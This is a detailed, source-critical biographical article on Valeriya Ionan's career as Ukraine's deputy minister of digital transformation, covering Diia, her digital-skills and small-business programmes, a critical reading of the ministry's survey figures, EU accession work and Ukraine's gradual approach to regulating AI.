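# The career of Valeriya Ionan, former deputy minister of digital transformation of Ukraine

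## From business to the Ministry of Digital Transformation

Valeriya Ionan is a Ukrainian entrepreneur who was a deputy minister in her country's Ministry of Digital Transformation from 2019 to 2025. She joined at 28, after several years of starting companies. The ministry was created in 2019 to move public services online, and its best-known product is Diia, a state app that puts identity documents and government services on a citizen's phone. The Cabinet of Ministers ended Ionan's appointment on 27 May 2025, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Cabinet dismisses Dpty Min of Digital Transformation for European Integration Ionan* (2025), and she became an adviser to Mykhailo Fedorov, the minister she had worked under throughout.

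### Companies and studies

Most of Ionan's ventures provided services to other businesses. Her biographies list Quadrate 28 first, a company she launched with a partner. *Valeriya Ionan*, a profile by STEM is FEM, a Ukrainian project that encourages girls into science and technology, describes it as the first company in Ukraine to use the "team on request" model, which it applied to marketing, sales, human resources and financial management. In this form of outsourcing, a company that needs, for example, a sales department uses a ready team assembled by an outside firm instead of recruiting its own. The model would appeal to a small business without enough work to keep a marketer and a finance manager busy all year.

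Mastercard's *Valeriya Ionan* (2023) describes Quadrate 28 in nearly the same words. Delphi Economic Forum's *Valeriya Ionan*, a speaker's biography for a conference in Greece, calls the firm only "a marketing agency", which may mean that it mostly sold marketing.

She also co-founded MC Today, an online magazine for entrepreneurs, and opened SMEA, an academy for entrepreneurs, with partners. She was the local organiser of DisruptHR, an existing series of events where people who work in human resources exchange ideas. According to STEM is FEM, she brought the series to Kyiv and Lviv, and 166 cities worldwide host it.

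These biographies give no founding dates for the companies. They place her business career before she entered government in 2019, so she worked on the companies in her twenties. They also give no figures for staff, clients or revenue, which makes it hard to judge from them how well any of the ventures did. STEM is FEM and Mastercard both describe Quadrate 28 and MC Today as firsts for Ukraine. But both published their profiles while Ionan was in office, in wording so similar that it probably comes from one text, so these claims are best read as her own description of her companies.

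Ionan holds bachelor's degrees in management and in Spanish translation. She then took courses from the MBA programme of Edinburgh Business School Eastern Europe, though her biographies differ slightly on which ones she completed. STEM is FEM lists certificates in marketing, organisational behaviour and negotiations, with project management and economics still under way. The Delphi Economic Forum lists the same three certificates plus human resources and economics. The STEM is FEM profile is probably older, written before she finished economics. Metaverse Safety Week's *Valeriya Ionan* calls her a graduate of the school but lists only the same five certificates. Each certificate covers one course, and no biography lists the full MBA.

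### The ministry and Diia

Volodymyr Zelenskyy won the presidency in 2019 with a promise to build a "state in a smartphone". Fedorov had run the digital side of that campaign, as RBC-Ukraine (2023) noted. The parliament, the Verkhovna Rada, approved Prime Minister Oleksii Honcharuk's cabinet with 281 votes, and Fedorov joined it on 29 August as vice prime minister and minister of digital transformation. At 28, the same age as Ionan, he was the youngest member of a Ukrainian cabinet to date. His new ministry took over from a smaller body, the State Agency on E-governance, and on 18 September the cabinet adopted the regulation that governs the ministry.

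What the slogan meant in practice is clearest from Harvard ALI Social Impact Review's *Digital Transformation in Ukraine*, an article written from the ministry's side. Citizens would deal with a paperless state and never visit a government office, and the service would be as quick as Uber, Booking or Airbnb. The ministry turned this into four targets for 2024:

- put all public services online
- bring high-speed internet to 95 per cent of settlements, their social facilities and transport infrastructure
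- teach six million Ukrainians digital skills
- raise the IT industry's share of GDP to 10 per cent

It also wanted a fifth of services to run automatically, with no official involved. In November 2019, Honcharuk responded to complaints that the state budget included no money for the project. He said that every ministry had planned its own spending on digitisation and that Fedorov's ministry also had a separate budget.

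Fedorov had two jobs, Ionan explained in *We will win this war* (2022), an interview with the Georgian business outlet BM.GE. He ran his own ministry, and he held the rank of vice prime minister because he also coordinated digital work in the other ministries and in the regions. To give him someone to work with there, the government created the post of chief digital transformation officer in various state institutions. Within Fedorov's ministry, each deputy was responsible for one direction and one of the goals. Ionan had the third goal, which involved six million people. Fedorov stayed until January 2026, when he moved to the defence ministry.

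Diia, Ukrainian for "action", launched on 6 February 2020 as a phone app and a web portal. The app holds digital versions of a person's documents that have the same legal force as the plastic or paper ones. It also includes an electronic signature, which protects users by storing part of their sensitive data in the cloud and part on the phone. The portal offers more services than the app. Ukrainians use Diia to pay taxes, apply for pensions and register a business, which takes up to ten minutes, and since 2024 they have been able to marry through the app. More than 22.5 million people used Diia in the second half of 2025, according to Digital State UA's *How Ukraine's Digital State Became a Model for Resilience and Reinvention*. This is an official figure, since Digital State UA is a ministry project.

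A week before the Russian invasion of February 2022, Ukraine passed a law that let the state store its data in the cloud, and Diia's services kept working after missiles hit data centres. The ministry then added wartime services that nobody had planned in 2019: a temporary document for people who had lost their papers, claims for damaged housing, and a chatbot that let citizens report the positions of Russian troops.

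It is harder to tell how close the ministry came to its first target. In April 2022 Ionan told BM.GE that the ministry had met every benchmark so far and was on pace for the rest. The portal then offered more than 70 services. By February 2025 it had over 130, she said in *Interview with the Deputy Minister for European Integration of Ukraine* (2025), published by GovStack, an international initiative that helps governments build digital services. The target was 100 per cent, but she did not say in either interview how many public services Ukraine has in all.

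Diia is also the name of a family of projects around the app. They include Diia.City, a legal and tax regime for IT companies, and Diia.Engine, a tool that lets state agencies build their own services with little programming. GovStack introduced Ionan as a "co-creator" of the whole family. *Valeriya Ionan*, a profile by Vital Voices, which supports women leaders and made her a fellow in 2024, is more exact. It credits her with directly leading two of six projects, the training platform Diia.Education and the small-business programme Diia.Business. That fits her own description of how the deputies divided the work. The app's 22.5 million users are a result of the ministry's work, to which she contributed at most indirectly.

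### Recruitment and first appointment

Ionan has explained why she suited the job more fully than how she got it. When she left in 2025, she wrote on Facebook that almost six years earlier she had "said 'yes'" to a position that became the greatest adventure of her life, according to dev.ua's *Deputy Minister of Digital Transformation Valeria Ionan is leaving the position*. Someone had evidently offered her the job, but she did not name that person in the quoted passage or in the interviews with BM.GE and GovStack.

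Ionan has described the kind of person the ministry wanted. She told BM.GE that most of the deputies were founders of businesses and startups who had never worked in government, and that she thought this was one of the main reasons for the ministry's success. She made the same point about herself in an interview with Berlin Global Dialogue, summarised by Digital State UA. In the private sector, she said, "you are trained to think user-first, move fast, and focus on outcomes", and she brought that habit into government by treating citizens as customers. As a former deputy minister, she has a reason to favour this account, but her own hiring fits the pattern she describes. Fedorov needed someone to teach digital skills to six million people and to help small firms, and Ionan had run a magazine and an academy for entrepreneurs.

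Ionan's biographies say she was appointed in 2019 but do not give the exact date. It cannot have been before 29 August, when the ministry was created. The Delphi Economic Forum says she was on the team "right from the start", and she describes her time there as "almost six years". Both suggest she was appointed that autumn.

Ionan's first title was probably plain "deputy minister". An undated contact list of the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine gives her title only as *Заступник Міністра* (deputy minister). It lists her below Fedorov, his first deputy Oleksiy Vyskub, and Oleksandr Bornyakov, a deputy of the same rank who would succeed Fedorov as minister in 2026. Ukrinform's *Cabinet appoints new deputy minister of digital transformation* (2020) reports that the cabinet made Liudmyla Riabchynska a deputy minister there on 18 March 2020. Riabchynska is not on the list, so it seems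 to date from the ministry's first months, unless it was made after she had left.

The evidence supports calling Ionan "one of the youngest" deputy ministers in Ukraine, as the Delphi Economic Forum and e-Governance Conference's *Valeriya Ionan* (2024) do. Vital Voices calls her the youngest. All three give her age as 28, but none compares it with anyone else's. Proving the stronger claim would require the birth dates of all the deputy ministers then in office, and there were many. UNIAN, a Ukrainian news agency, named eight new ones in four ministries on 18 September 2019 alone. Her age was less remarkable within her own ministry, whose head was no older.

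The words "for European integration" were added to Ionan's title later, although other ministries already used them. The eight appointments that UNIAN reported in September 2019 included two deputy ministers "for European Integration", one for infrastructure and one for veterans' affairs. By April 2022 Ionan was doing the equivalent job in her own ministry. She confirmed to BM.GE that she handled EU matters, which for her meant the EU's digital single market, and said every Ukrainian ministry had a deputy with this duty. BM.GE introduced her simply as deputy minister. The earliest dated use of the longer title is Mastercard's, in 2023, as "Deputy Minister for Eurointegration". Vital Voices still called her deputy minister in 2024, but the cabinet's decision of May 2025 used the full title.

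Mastercard lists European integration among her duties after the national digital literacy programme, the growth of small and medium-sized firms, and digital transformation in the regions, so the longer title is a poor guide to how she spent her time.

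## Digital skills, small business and regional programmes

Ionan's largest task in office was teaching six million people digital skills. The ministry began with its first national survey, at the end of 2019, which found that 53 per cent of adults fell short of basic digital skills and 15 per cent had none. This was a problem for a government that wanted every public service online. Honcharuk publicised the result on Facebook and promised a free learning site, to launch on 21 January 2020, according to Ukrinform's *Over half of Ukrainians have below-average digital skills*.

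### Diia.Education

The site started with three courses, grew to 50 as demand rose during the pandemic, and now offers more than 370 free products, according to Digital State UA's *Diia.Education*. The main format is the "educational series", a filmed course with tests and a certificate at the end. The site also offers podcasts, guides, and simulators in which users work through situations from a particular job.

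A user typically starts with a test of interests or skills and chooses courses based on the result. According to Digital State UA's *Ukraine Accelerates E-Literacy Through Public Infrastructure*, the user then moves on to a simulator and a catalogue of vacancies from the country's five largest job sites, where they can apply with a CV and the certificates. One of the tests, the Digigram, measures digital skills against European standards and has its own certificate. According to Diia.Education's *About the project*, it should do for digital skills what IELTS and TOEFL do for English. In a focus group for Diia.Education's *Digital Literacy Research* (2023), a teacher said that her first certificate arrived without her surname, but that the support service called back within ten minutes to say it was fixed.

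Foreign money was important from the start. EGAP, a Swiss-Ukrainian programme for digital government that the East Europe Foundation runs in Ukraine, supported the launch. In 2023 Ionan led a relaunch backed by Google.org, Google's charitable arm. The relaunch focused on retraining more than 6.5 million people the war had displaced within Ukraine, according to Apolitical's *Diia.Education*. That year Ionan argued in an article for the Atlantic Council that training had to meet the immediate needs of the wartime job market without neglecting the skills the economy would need later.

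The programme also reached schools through IT Studios, a rewritten computer science course. Fifty schools piloted it before the ministry opened it to all schools in September 2023. Ionan later said that more than 30 per cent of schools used the course, according to *With the EU support a survey on the use of IT studios*, a notice from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). The materials now cover grades 1 to 11.

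Ionan can claim more credit for this programme than for the Diia app. In a case study, the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, thanked her as the person who "initiated and has successfully been leading" the work on digital skills in education. The platform's managers contributed to the study, so it is not independent, but it matches the other accounts of who was in charge.

The platform has 2.9 million registered users. The ministry says it met its target in 2023 by "engaging" six million Ukrainians in digital literacy programmes. But EGAP's *A study of digital literacy among Ukrainians* describes the original target as helping six million people "develop good digital competence", which is harder. The participation figure does not show whether the ministry achieved this, because people can take part in a programme without becoming competent.

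### The digital skills surveys

The surveys are a better test because they cover the whole adult population, not only the people who signed up. Interviewers questioned 1,800 people aged 18 to 70 face to face in 2019 and another 1,800 in 2021. In October and November 2023 they questioned 2,005, with a sampling error of 2.2 percentage points, according to Diia.Education's slide summary, *Дослідження цифрової грамотності в Україні* (2023). The ministry ran a fourth survey in 2025. EGAP, which helped pay for the platform, also supported the surveys.

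The first three surveys used a European Commission method. Respondents say which digital tasks they have done in the past three months, and the researchers assume that anyone who did a task has the skill for it. The tasks fall into four areas: finding information, communicating, solving problems, and using software to create or edit content. A person has "basic skills" if they reach at least the basic level in all four.

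The threshold is low. Someone who read the news online, sent an email, paid a bill through internet banking and typed a document in Word would meet it. Without the Word document, or something like it, the same person would be rated "low skills".

| Year | No skills | Low | Basic | Above basic | Basic or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 15.1% | 37.9% | 21.5% | 25.5% | 47.0% |
| 2021 | 11.2% | 36.6% | 19.6% | 32.6% | 52.2% |
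| 2023 | 7.2% | 33.2% | 21.6% | 38.0% | 59.6% |
| 2025 | 4% | – | – | – | 57.5% |

From 2019 to 2023, the share of adults with at least basic skills rose by 12.6 percentage points, the figure the ministry quotes most often. (Ionan's foreword to the 2023 report mistakenly says that the share *below* basic "increased" by that amount, when it fell.) The gain is real but smaller than the target. Even if the entire pre-war population of about 41 million had improved at the same rate as the adults surveyed, just over five million people would have gained basic skills.

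Nearly all of the gain came from content skills. In 2023, 39.8 per cent of adults had no content skills, almost the same as the 40.4 per cent who fell below basic overall, and the two figures were also close in 2019 and 2021. The overall figure therefore mostly depends on how many people had recently used a word processor, a spreadsheet or an editing program. The share who edited photos, video or audio rose from 26 to 44 per cent between 2019 and 2023, so some of the measured progress may come from people editing pictures on their phones.

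In 2025 the share of Ukrainians with basic digital skills or better was two points lower than in 2023, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A change of method could also explain it. In 2023 the researchers had recommended that later surveys adopt the EU's revised method, which adds online safety as a fifth area. Digital State UA's *96% of Ukrainians Now Have Digital Skills* gives the ministry's account of six years of steady progress and credits Diia.Education with driving it, but the 96 per cent includes everyone with any digital skill at all. The ministry also claimed that Ukraine's 60 per cent in 2023 compared well with the EU's 54 per cent in 2021. The researchers had said the revised method was necessary for comparisons with European countries, which weakens that claim.

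The surveys cannot show that Diia.Education caused the improvement, because each one questioned a new sample of people and none compared similar people who had and had not taken the courses. The war makes even the trend uncertain. Millions of people had moved by 2023, interviewers could not work in the occupied areas, and the sample relied on population data from January 2021. The researchers wrote that migration did "not make it possible to make reliable comparisons" with the earlier surveys.

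The details also suggest that the platform was not the main cause. The share with no skills fell most among people aged 60 to 70, from 46.7 per cent in 2019 to 33.2 in 2021 and 17.4 in 2023. This age group was also the least familiar with the platform, and 60.5 per cent of them first heard of it from the interviewer in 2023. Much of the improvement had already happened by 2021, when only 16 per cent of all adults knew the platform's name.

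The researchers attributed the fall in people without skills mainly to ageing, as middle-aged people who already use the internet grow older and replace those who do not. This can explain only part of the fall, because only about a third of the people in the 60–70 group are new to it after four years. A rough calculation from the 2019 figures suggests that ageing alone would have left about 36 per cent of the group without skills in 2023, roughly twice the actual share. The pandemic could well explain much of the rest, because it pushed shopping, banking and contact with family online. Diia.Education probably helped some of its users, but these surveys do not measure how much.

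The ministry's estimate of the economic benefit is weaker still. The ministry and the job site Jooble analysed 1.74 million vacancies and calculated that employees with digital skills earn 81.3 per cent more than those without, and that above-basic skills add €110.8 billion a year to GDP. But the most digitally skilled Ukrainians are also younger and better educated, and many work in jobs that would pay more anyway, so the pay gap does not show how much a course raises earnings.

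The Kyiv International Institute of Sociology, an outside pollster, has measured the use of digital government services, which is closer to the original purpose. Its survey in September and October 2025, carried out for the UN Development Programme (UNDP) in partnership with the ministry, found that nearly 60 per cent of Ukrainians used these services, according to Ukrinform's *Nearly 60% of Ukrainians use digital government services, most often through Diia*.

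### Diia.Business

Ionan's second programme, Diia.Business, was for people who wanted to start or expand a small firm and had to look for advice in many places. The ministry launched it in February 2020 and has run it jointly with the state's Entrepreneurship and Export Promotion Office since May 2021. The portal has more than 160 business ideas, along with guides, export tools and information on finance, according to Digital State UA's *Ukraine Expands SME Support Net*. Users can also log in and book a free consultation on a subject they choose.

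The other half of the programme is a network of advice centres in 14 Ukrainian cities. They offer entrepreneurs consultations, training and pop-up stands where they can test their products on customers. Local partners and donors share the cost. According to Kharkiv IT Cluster's *Diia.Business in Kharkiv*, the local association of IT companies proposed the Kharkiv centre, and the British government's aid budget and Partnership for a Strong Ukraine, a donor initiative, funded it.

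After the invasion of 2022, the programme gained a different group of clients, Ukrainians who had fled abroad. Many needed to know how to stay there legally before they could think about a business. Interfax-Ukraine's *Digital Transformation Ministry to open Diia.Business center in Warsaw for IDPs* (2022) reported that the ministry had announced a centre in Warsaw, opening on 17 May 2022, to advise them on refugee status, work and how to open a company in Poland. Polish government bodies were partners and Mastercard supported it. Ionan told PAIH, the Polish investment and trade agency, that the ministry had had no plans for centres outside Ukraine before the war. She said it was nice to see the brand become international, and sad that war was the reason.

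The ministry also set up a virtual centre. Its advisers consulted remotely with Ukrainians in Poland, Germany and five other EU countries, then sent each client a written plan. The Warsaw centre received 12,000 visitors in its first two years, according to *Diya.Business in Warsaw celebrates 2 years* (2024), a post by Consultant, a legal services company whose founder attended the anniversary party.

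BRDO, a Ukrainian policy think tank, quoted Ionan as saying that more than 13 million users had visited the portal in almost five years. Digital State UA's report on a new centre in Dnipro cites the ministry's figure of over 50,000 online consultations. That is about one consultation for every 260 visitors, so most visitors probably just read something on the site. Neither figure shows how many firms opened, survived or exported because of the advice, which was the programme's aim.

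### Digital officers, the CDTO Campus and WINWIN

Ionan was also responsible for digital transformation in the regions, where the ministry depended on other authorities to carry out its plans. It worked through chief digital transformation officers (CDTOs) in those authorities, a post it had introduced in 2020. There were 54 CDTOs in 2022, which Ionan thought was far too few, according to UNN's *National project to train digital transformation leaders launches in Ukraine*. Digital State UA's *Ukraine Expands CDTO Mandate from Digital Transformation to Innovation* records 61 by April 2025: 17 in ministries, 29 in other central bodies and 15 in the wartime regional administrations. Ukraine has 24 regions besides Crimea and the capital, so at least nine had no CDTO.

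One obstacle was a shortage of candidates. Universities did not train people for the job, a member of the project told Interfax-Ukraine, so in November 2023 the ministry started its own school, the CDTO Campus. According to Apolitical's *CDTO Campus*, the team first looked at more than 200 digital programmes around the world. The school's courses cover subjects that a business course would leave out, such as legislation, state IT systems and work in a crisis. The Campus and UNDP (2025) ran a four-month programme for 25 women officials, with 16 weekly webinars and two in-person sessions.

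The Campus credits Fedorov and Ionan with leading its creation, and she has written about it in a column for the Ukrainian news outlet 24 Kanal. Mind's *Two Years of CDTO Campus*, an interview with the people in charge, calls her the "project visionary" and names others as the managers. The East Europe Foundation implements both the Campus and EGAP. Ionan seems to have conceived the school and won support for it, while others ran it day to day.

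The ministry publishes regional scores covering online services, internet infrastructure and conditions for business. The average rose from 30 to 44.9 points out of 100 in 2025, according to EGAP's *Digital Transformation Index*. EGAP also helped to develop the scoring method. The increase is large, but the average does not show how much of it came from the CDTOs' work and how much from new cables or services that the central government built for the whole country. Ionan also left office in May 2025.

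In April 2025, as part of WINWIN, the national innovation strategy to 2030, the ministry asked the CDTOs to lead innovation as well as digitisation in their institutions. A speaker's biography from Tech Europe credits Ionan with "spearheading innovation" through the strategy and lists it beside Diia.Education, Diia.Business and the Campus. The phrase is too vague to show which decisions were hers. The CDTOs' wider duty is the clearest link between WINWIN and her other work, because it brought into the strategy officials who were already responsible for digital reform in ministries and regions.

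### The state audit of 2025

The Accounting Chamber, Ukraine's state audit body, examined the ministry's work on public services from 2022 to mid-2024. The audit covered Diia, not Ionan's programmes, but some of the criticism concerned how the ministry measures its own success. The auditors reported that the ministry had met its planned targets despite incomplete funding. They also objected in *Digitalization of administrative services* (2025) that two government strategies set incompatible goals. One called for 200 services on the portal by 2024, while the other called for all of them, more than two thousand, which the auditors judged unrealistic.

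Ionan's interviews about the ministry's first target leave out that total. The auditors counted 209 services on Diia in 2024, while Ionan told GovStack there were about 130, so they probably counted differently. By either count, the ministry had put only about a tenth of the total, or less, on the portal.

The auditors' second objection was that the ministry had no approved method for judging the quality of its services. The ministry reported that 79 per cent of the app's users were satisfied, but the auditors said nobody could rely on that figure without such a method. Ionan's programmes have a similar weakness, since the ministry mostly reports how many people registered, visited or took part.

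Fedorov attended the Chamber's meeting, accepted the findings and promised to solve the problems. He called the joint work a step towards building trust. A week later Hennadiy Plis, the Chamber member responsible for the audit, told a parliamentary committee that the ministry was carrying out the recommendations and planned to approve a method for assessing quality and user satisfaction by 28 February, according to the Accounting Chamber's *Corruption risks reduced by UAH 6.5 billion* (2025).

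## European integration, foreign partnerships and AI rules

Besides her domestic programmes, Ionan was responsible for her ministry's part in European integration, which involves bringing Ukrainian law and institutions into line with the EU's so that Ukraine can join. A notice for a meeting on 1 December 2020, American Chamber of Commerce in Ukraine's *Online Media & Communication Committee meeting Valeriya Ionan* (2020), already lists her as deputy minister "on European Integration Issues", more than two years before the Mastercard profile used a similar title.

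### EU accession

Much of the job is comparing each EU law in the ministry's field with the Ukrainian law on the same subject. Officials make the comparisons and draft changes where the laws differ. The deputy minister is responsible for this work and speaks for the ministry in talks with the European Commission, the EU's executive. In August 2026 the ministry was testing an AI tool that drafts the comparison tables for a specialist to check, according to that month's transcript of parliament's digital transformation committee. Olha Krevska held Ionan's old post by then.

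The EU divides membership talks into chapters, and Ionan's former ministry coordinates Chapter 10, on digital transformation and media. The chapter includes telecoms, cybersecurity, electronic identity, data, semiconductors and AI. Before negotiations on a chapter open, the Commission screens the candidate's laws to see how closely they match EU law.

For Chapter 10 this meant a two-day session in Brussels. Digital State UA's *Ukraine's Digital Drive Moves EU Accession Forward* describes the session but doesn't give its date. It must have taken place between June 2024, when the EU formally opened accession talks with Ukraine, and May 2025, when Ionan left office. The ministry and other state bodies had spent months preparing, reviewing about 120 EU acts and writing more than 120 pages of answers to a Commission questionnaire.

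Olha Stefanishyna, then deputy prime minister for European integration, led the delegation. Ionan coordinated the chapter and chaired the session for Ukraine, while others handled particular subjects. Her fellow deputy minister Oleksandr Bornyakov, for example, presented the country's progress in AI.

The Atlantic Council, an American think tank where Ionan is now a fellow, writes in her biography that she "coordinated and represented Ukraine's position in negotiations" on Chapter 10. Her work came before negotiations on the chapter began, however. On 30 June 2026, Deputy Prime Minister Taras Kachka told the parliamentary committee that the EU had still not opened the group of chapters that includes Chapter 10, according to the transcript. He expected it to do so that summer.

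Digital State UA reports that the Commission called Ukraine's progress in the chapter "well advanced", and Kachka said it was one of the chapters Ukraine could close fastest. To close it, Ukraine must bring its laws into line with the EU's and show that it has the staff and independent regulators to enforce them. It must first meet separate conditions on the rule of law and corruption, which are outside the ministry's control. Kachka thought Ukraine could realistically finish the talks in 2028 and join the EU in 2030.

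Ukraine has already gained some benefits of EU membership. In 2022, when Ionan was handling EU matters, it joined the Digital Europe Programme, which funds digital technology and skills. The EU has also recognised Ukraine as a trusted country under its rules on electronic identity and signatures. At the Brussels session Ukraine asked to join "Roam Like at Home", which lets travellers use their phones at domestic prices. It joined in January 2026, after Ionan had left, though Kachka warned in June that the arrangement requires full compliance with EU telecoms law and that Ukraine was still behind. Digital State UA does not credit any of these steps to a particular official, so Ionan's contribution is uncertain.

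### Technology companies, cyber aid and the GovTech Centre

Ionan also led the ministry's international relations team, according to the 2024 e-Governance Conference. Fedorov made her an adviser when he moved to the defence ministry in 2026, and the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Mykhailo Fedorov appoints Valeriya Ionan as adviser on international projects* gives the fullest account of what she did on that team.

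Ionan reportedly coordinated communications with Google, Cisco, Microsoft, Palantir and IBM, as well as with governments and international organisations, but the source does not give the results of each contact. The clearest results are in her own programmes, which Google's charitable arm and Mastercard supported. According to dev.ua, she assured the ministry's partners on leaving office that she would "remain the key contact", which suggests that some of these relationships depended on her personally.

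She also "contributed to coordinating" the Tallinn Mechanism, through which donor countries have coordinated civilian cyber aid to Ukraine since 2023. By January 2026 it had allocated €241.7 million. Donor governments supplied the money, and other Ukrainian agencies also deal with cyber security, so the total reflects the donors' generosity more than her work.

The third item is the GovTech Centre in Kyiv, which Ukraine opened with the World Economic Forum, the organisation that holds the Davos meetings. The centre brings officials and companies together to develop technology for public services, or "GovTech". It is the second of its kind in the world, after one in Berlin. The Ministry of Defence says that Ionan "facilitated" the launch. The ministry was announcing her as a new adviser and had reason to praise her, so the words "contributed" and "facilitated" probably mean that she was one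 of several people behind both projects.

### The AI roadmap and White Paper

Chapter 10 covers AI, among other subjects, so Ukraine will have to match the EU AI Act, the 2024 regulation that sets stricter duties for riskier uses of AI. The ministry chose to do this gradually. In October 2023 it published a roadmap, written with an expert committee of companies, scientists and educators, for what it called a bottom-up approach. Companies would first get voluntary tools to help them prepare, and a law modelled on the EU's would follow.

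The ministry's *Artificial intelligence regulation in Ukraine* (2023), which announced the roadmap, quotes Fedorov and Bornyakov. Fedorov also argued for the roadmap to foreign readers in the Atlantic Council's *Ukraine's AI road map seeks to balance innovation and security*. He wrote that the first phase would last two or three years, with no mandatory requirements or penalties.

The ministry's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence Regulation in Ukraine*, published for consultation in June 2024, explains the reasoning. Ukrainian lawmakers had almost no experience to draw on because AI was so new, so the ministry preferred to let others go first and "learn from other people's mistakes". A law would also need a regulator able to stop violations quickly, and Ukraine had neither the money nor the specialists to create one during the war. For comparison, the White Paper noted that Britain planned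 to spend £10 million just on preparing its existing regulators for AI.

The White Paper also argues that Ukraine should eventually copy the EU's rules instead of writing a lighter law of its own. Ukraine has committed to joining the EU, its home market is small, and 57 per cent of the AI companies in one survey had their headquarters abroad. Companies that sell to the EU must follow its rules anyway, and they usually find it cheaper to build one product to the strictest standard than to make a different version for each country.

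Neither stage covers defence. The ministry argued that restricting military AI at home would only put Ukraine at a disadvantage, because Russia would not accept similar limits. It wants international humanitarian law to govern military AI. The EU AI Act also exempts defence, as the Kyiv lawyers Kozhukhar and Petrenko point out in *Regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026).

For everyone else, the first tool is an impact assessment, a questionnaire used to rate a product's effect on human rights as low, medium or high. Ukraine is adapting it from HUDERIA, a method developed by the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. Products rated medium or high are the main candidates for the regulatory sandbox, where experts check products against the future law while companies are still developing or testing them. The White Paper also included plans for a legal advice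 service for companies that do not get a place, and for voluntary labels explaining how an AI system works.

A code of conduct followed in December 2024. The companies that signed it promised to manage the risks of their systems, protect data and report on how well they keep to the code, according to Kozhukhar and Petrenko.

Take-up has been modest. In its first year the sandbox received 90 applications, and 15 products passed an audit, according to dev.ua's *In 2026, the Ministry of Digital Affairs plans to develop a law*. Fourteen companies, including Grammarly and SoftServe, set up an organisation for the ethical use of AI. Ukraine has more than 240 AI companies, according to European Pravda's *What regulatory changes in AI should Ukraine prepare for?* (2026). The companies that volunteer are probably those with lawyers and export plans, rather than those most likely to cause harm.

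### The planned AI law

Work on the law itself began after Ionan left. In July 2025 the ministry started a project with EU4Digital, an EU programme for digital reform in neighbouring countries, to work out how to turn the EU AI Act into Ukrainian law. More than 150 people from government, parliament, universities and business attended the first workshops on 7 October, according to the ministry's *AI regulation* (2025).

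The target dates have changed several times. An undated timeline in the ministry's *Regulation* shows Ukraine developing the law between 2023 and 2026. In October 2025 the ministry said the self-regulation stage would end in 2027 and set 2030 as the deadline for putting EU standards into law. The government's programme for adapting to EU law, approved on 1 April 2026, sets a target of December 2028.

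A working group to prepare the bill first met in June 2026. It has over 100 members, including MPs, officials, campaigners and foreign experts, according to SUD.UA's *Artificial Intelligence in Ukraine Will Have Its Own Legal Framework* (2026). The ministry said the group would write the bill during 2026. At the committee meeting on 30 June, an official explained why the deadline was two years later. Parliament could pass a law sooner, but Ukraine also had to set up a regulator and hire and train staff. The ministry had not yet decided whether to put the existing telecoms regulator in charge of AI.

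MPs at that meeting disagreed about how closely to follow the EU. Kira Rudyk said that many European countries now found the AI Act too restrictive, and she wanted a Ukrainian version that left companies freer to compete. But Viktoriia Podhorna said that a law copying the Act would be out of date by 2028, and that Ukraine should go further to deal with job losses and disinformation.

Kachka answered that a candidate country must match the current rules and cannot wait for the EU to relax them. But he said Ukraine could design its own model as long as it fitted the EU's "socket", meaning the principles underlying the Act, such as fundamental rights, data protection and fair competition. Fedorov had sounded more independent a year earlier. He said in The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine will not mirror EU AI rules* (2025) that Ukraine would not adopt European acts "word for word" and was in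 no hurry. The EU has since postponed its own rules for high-risk AI to December 2027, as Ekonomichna Pravda reported.

On 20 August 2026 the group was still drafting the bill. A ministry official told the committee that it was long, that the group was working on it in parts, and that the group next aimed to produce a "conceptual document". Ferchuk, who had become minister about a month before, promised her full support, though she too considered the EU's rules very strict. In October the ministry was still publishing voluntary guidance, this time for scientists who use AI in research.

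### Protection before the law

One objection to the bottom-up approach is that people have little protection until the law passes. The official guidance on AI and human rights is not binding, according to the law firm CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Ukraine*. A company can ignore it without penalty.

The White Paper says that AI can discriminate when it helps decide who gets a job, a loan or state aid. A victim can go to court, but court cases are slow, and the system may treat many more people the same way before a judge rules. The ministry used this argument to show that Ukraine needs a regulator, but it applies equally to the years without one.

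The ministry says existing laws still apply. The most important is the law on personal data, which gives people a right to protection from automated decisions with legal consequences. This safeguard leaves gaps, as the committee found in August when it discussed Mriia, a state app that almost 4,500 schools use. Rudyk asked how Mriia protected children's data when it used AI to find gaps in their learning. Officials replied that the AI, supplied by Google, received no personal data, and that Mriia's own system matched the results to each pupil. Ferchuk said the app complied with data protection law. But the officials could not tell the MPs where the data were stored, and offered to explain at a separate meeting. The EU AI Act treats some systems that assess pupils as high-risk and requires their makers to document them in advance, so a similar Ukrainian law could settle such questions before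 a school started using the app.

Meanwhile, the state is making AI available to far more people. About three million used the AI agent in the Diia app in May 2026, its first month, according to SUD.UA's *Ukraine Plans to Integrate AI into Government Bodies by 2030* (2026).

Waiting to pass a binding AI law made sense in 2024, because a law that nobody could enforce would have protected few people. That argument is weaker now. The voluntary stage was supposed to prepare the state as well as companies, yet two years after the White Paper the lack of a regulator was still the main reason for delay. Because of the delay, customers in Ukraine must rely on older laws and voluntary commitments, even when the Ukrainian companies they buy from have to meet the AI Act's requirements in the EU.

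### Ionan's part in the AI rules

Ionan's connection with these rules was mostly indirect. She coordinated the accession chapter that includes AI, but Bornyakov presented the subject even at the session she chaired. He also spoke for the White Paper in the ministry's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in Ukraine* (2024), and Fedorov wrote its foreword. The Atlantic Council's biography of Ionan lists her main achievements in office but does not mention AI rules.

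Two international steps on AI were closer to her duties. In March 2025 Ukraine asked to become an observer on the European AI Board, where EU countries coordinate how they apply the Act. On 15 May, less than two weeks before she left, the ministry announced that Ukraine had signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, according to the lawyer Bilyk's *Ukraine Signs AI Convention* (2025). Her team may have helped with both. But the ministry's AI team represented Ukraine at its first Board meeting that October, according to the ministry's *Ukraine joins the European AI Board* (2025).

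While in office, she seems to have said little, if anything, publicly about the roadmap or the EU AI Act. Digital State UA quotes her on the Brussels session, but her comment was about accession as a whole: "Digital transformation can become a key driver of Ukraine's EU accession". Her articles on AI in government date from 2026, after her time as deputy minister.

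## Work since leaving office and views on AI in government

Ionan left office on 27 May 2025. Taras Melnychuk, the government's representative in parliament, announced the cabinet's decision on Telegram, according to UNN's *Cabinet of Ministers carried out personnel changes*, and she confirmed it on Facebook the same day. dev.ua's *Fedorov's former deputy at the Ministry of Digital Transformation became his advisor* later misdated her announcement to the summer.

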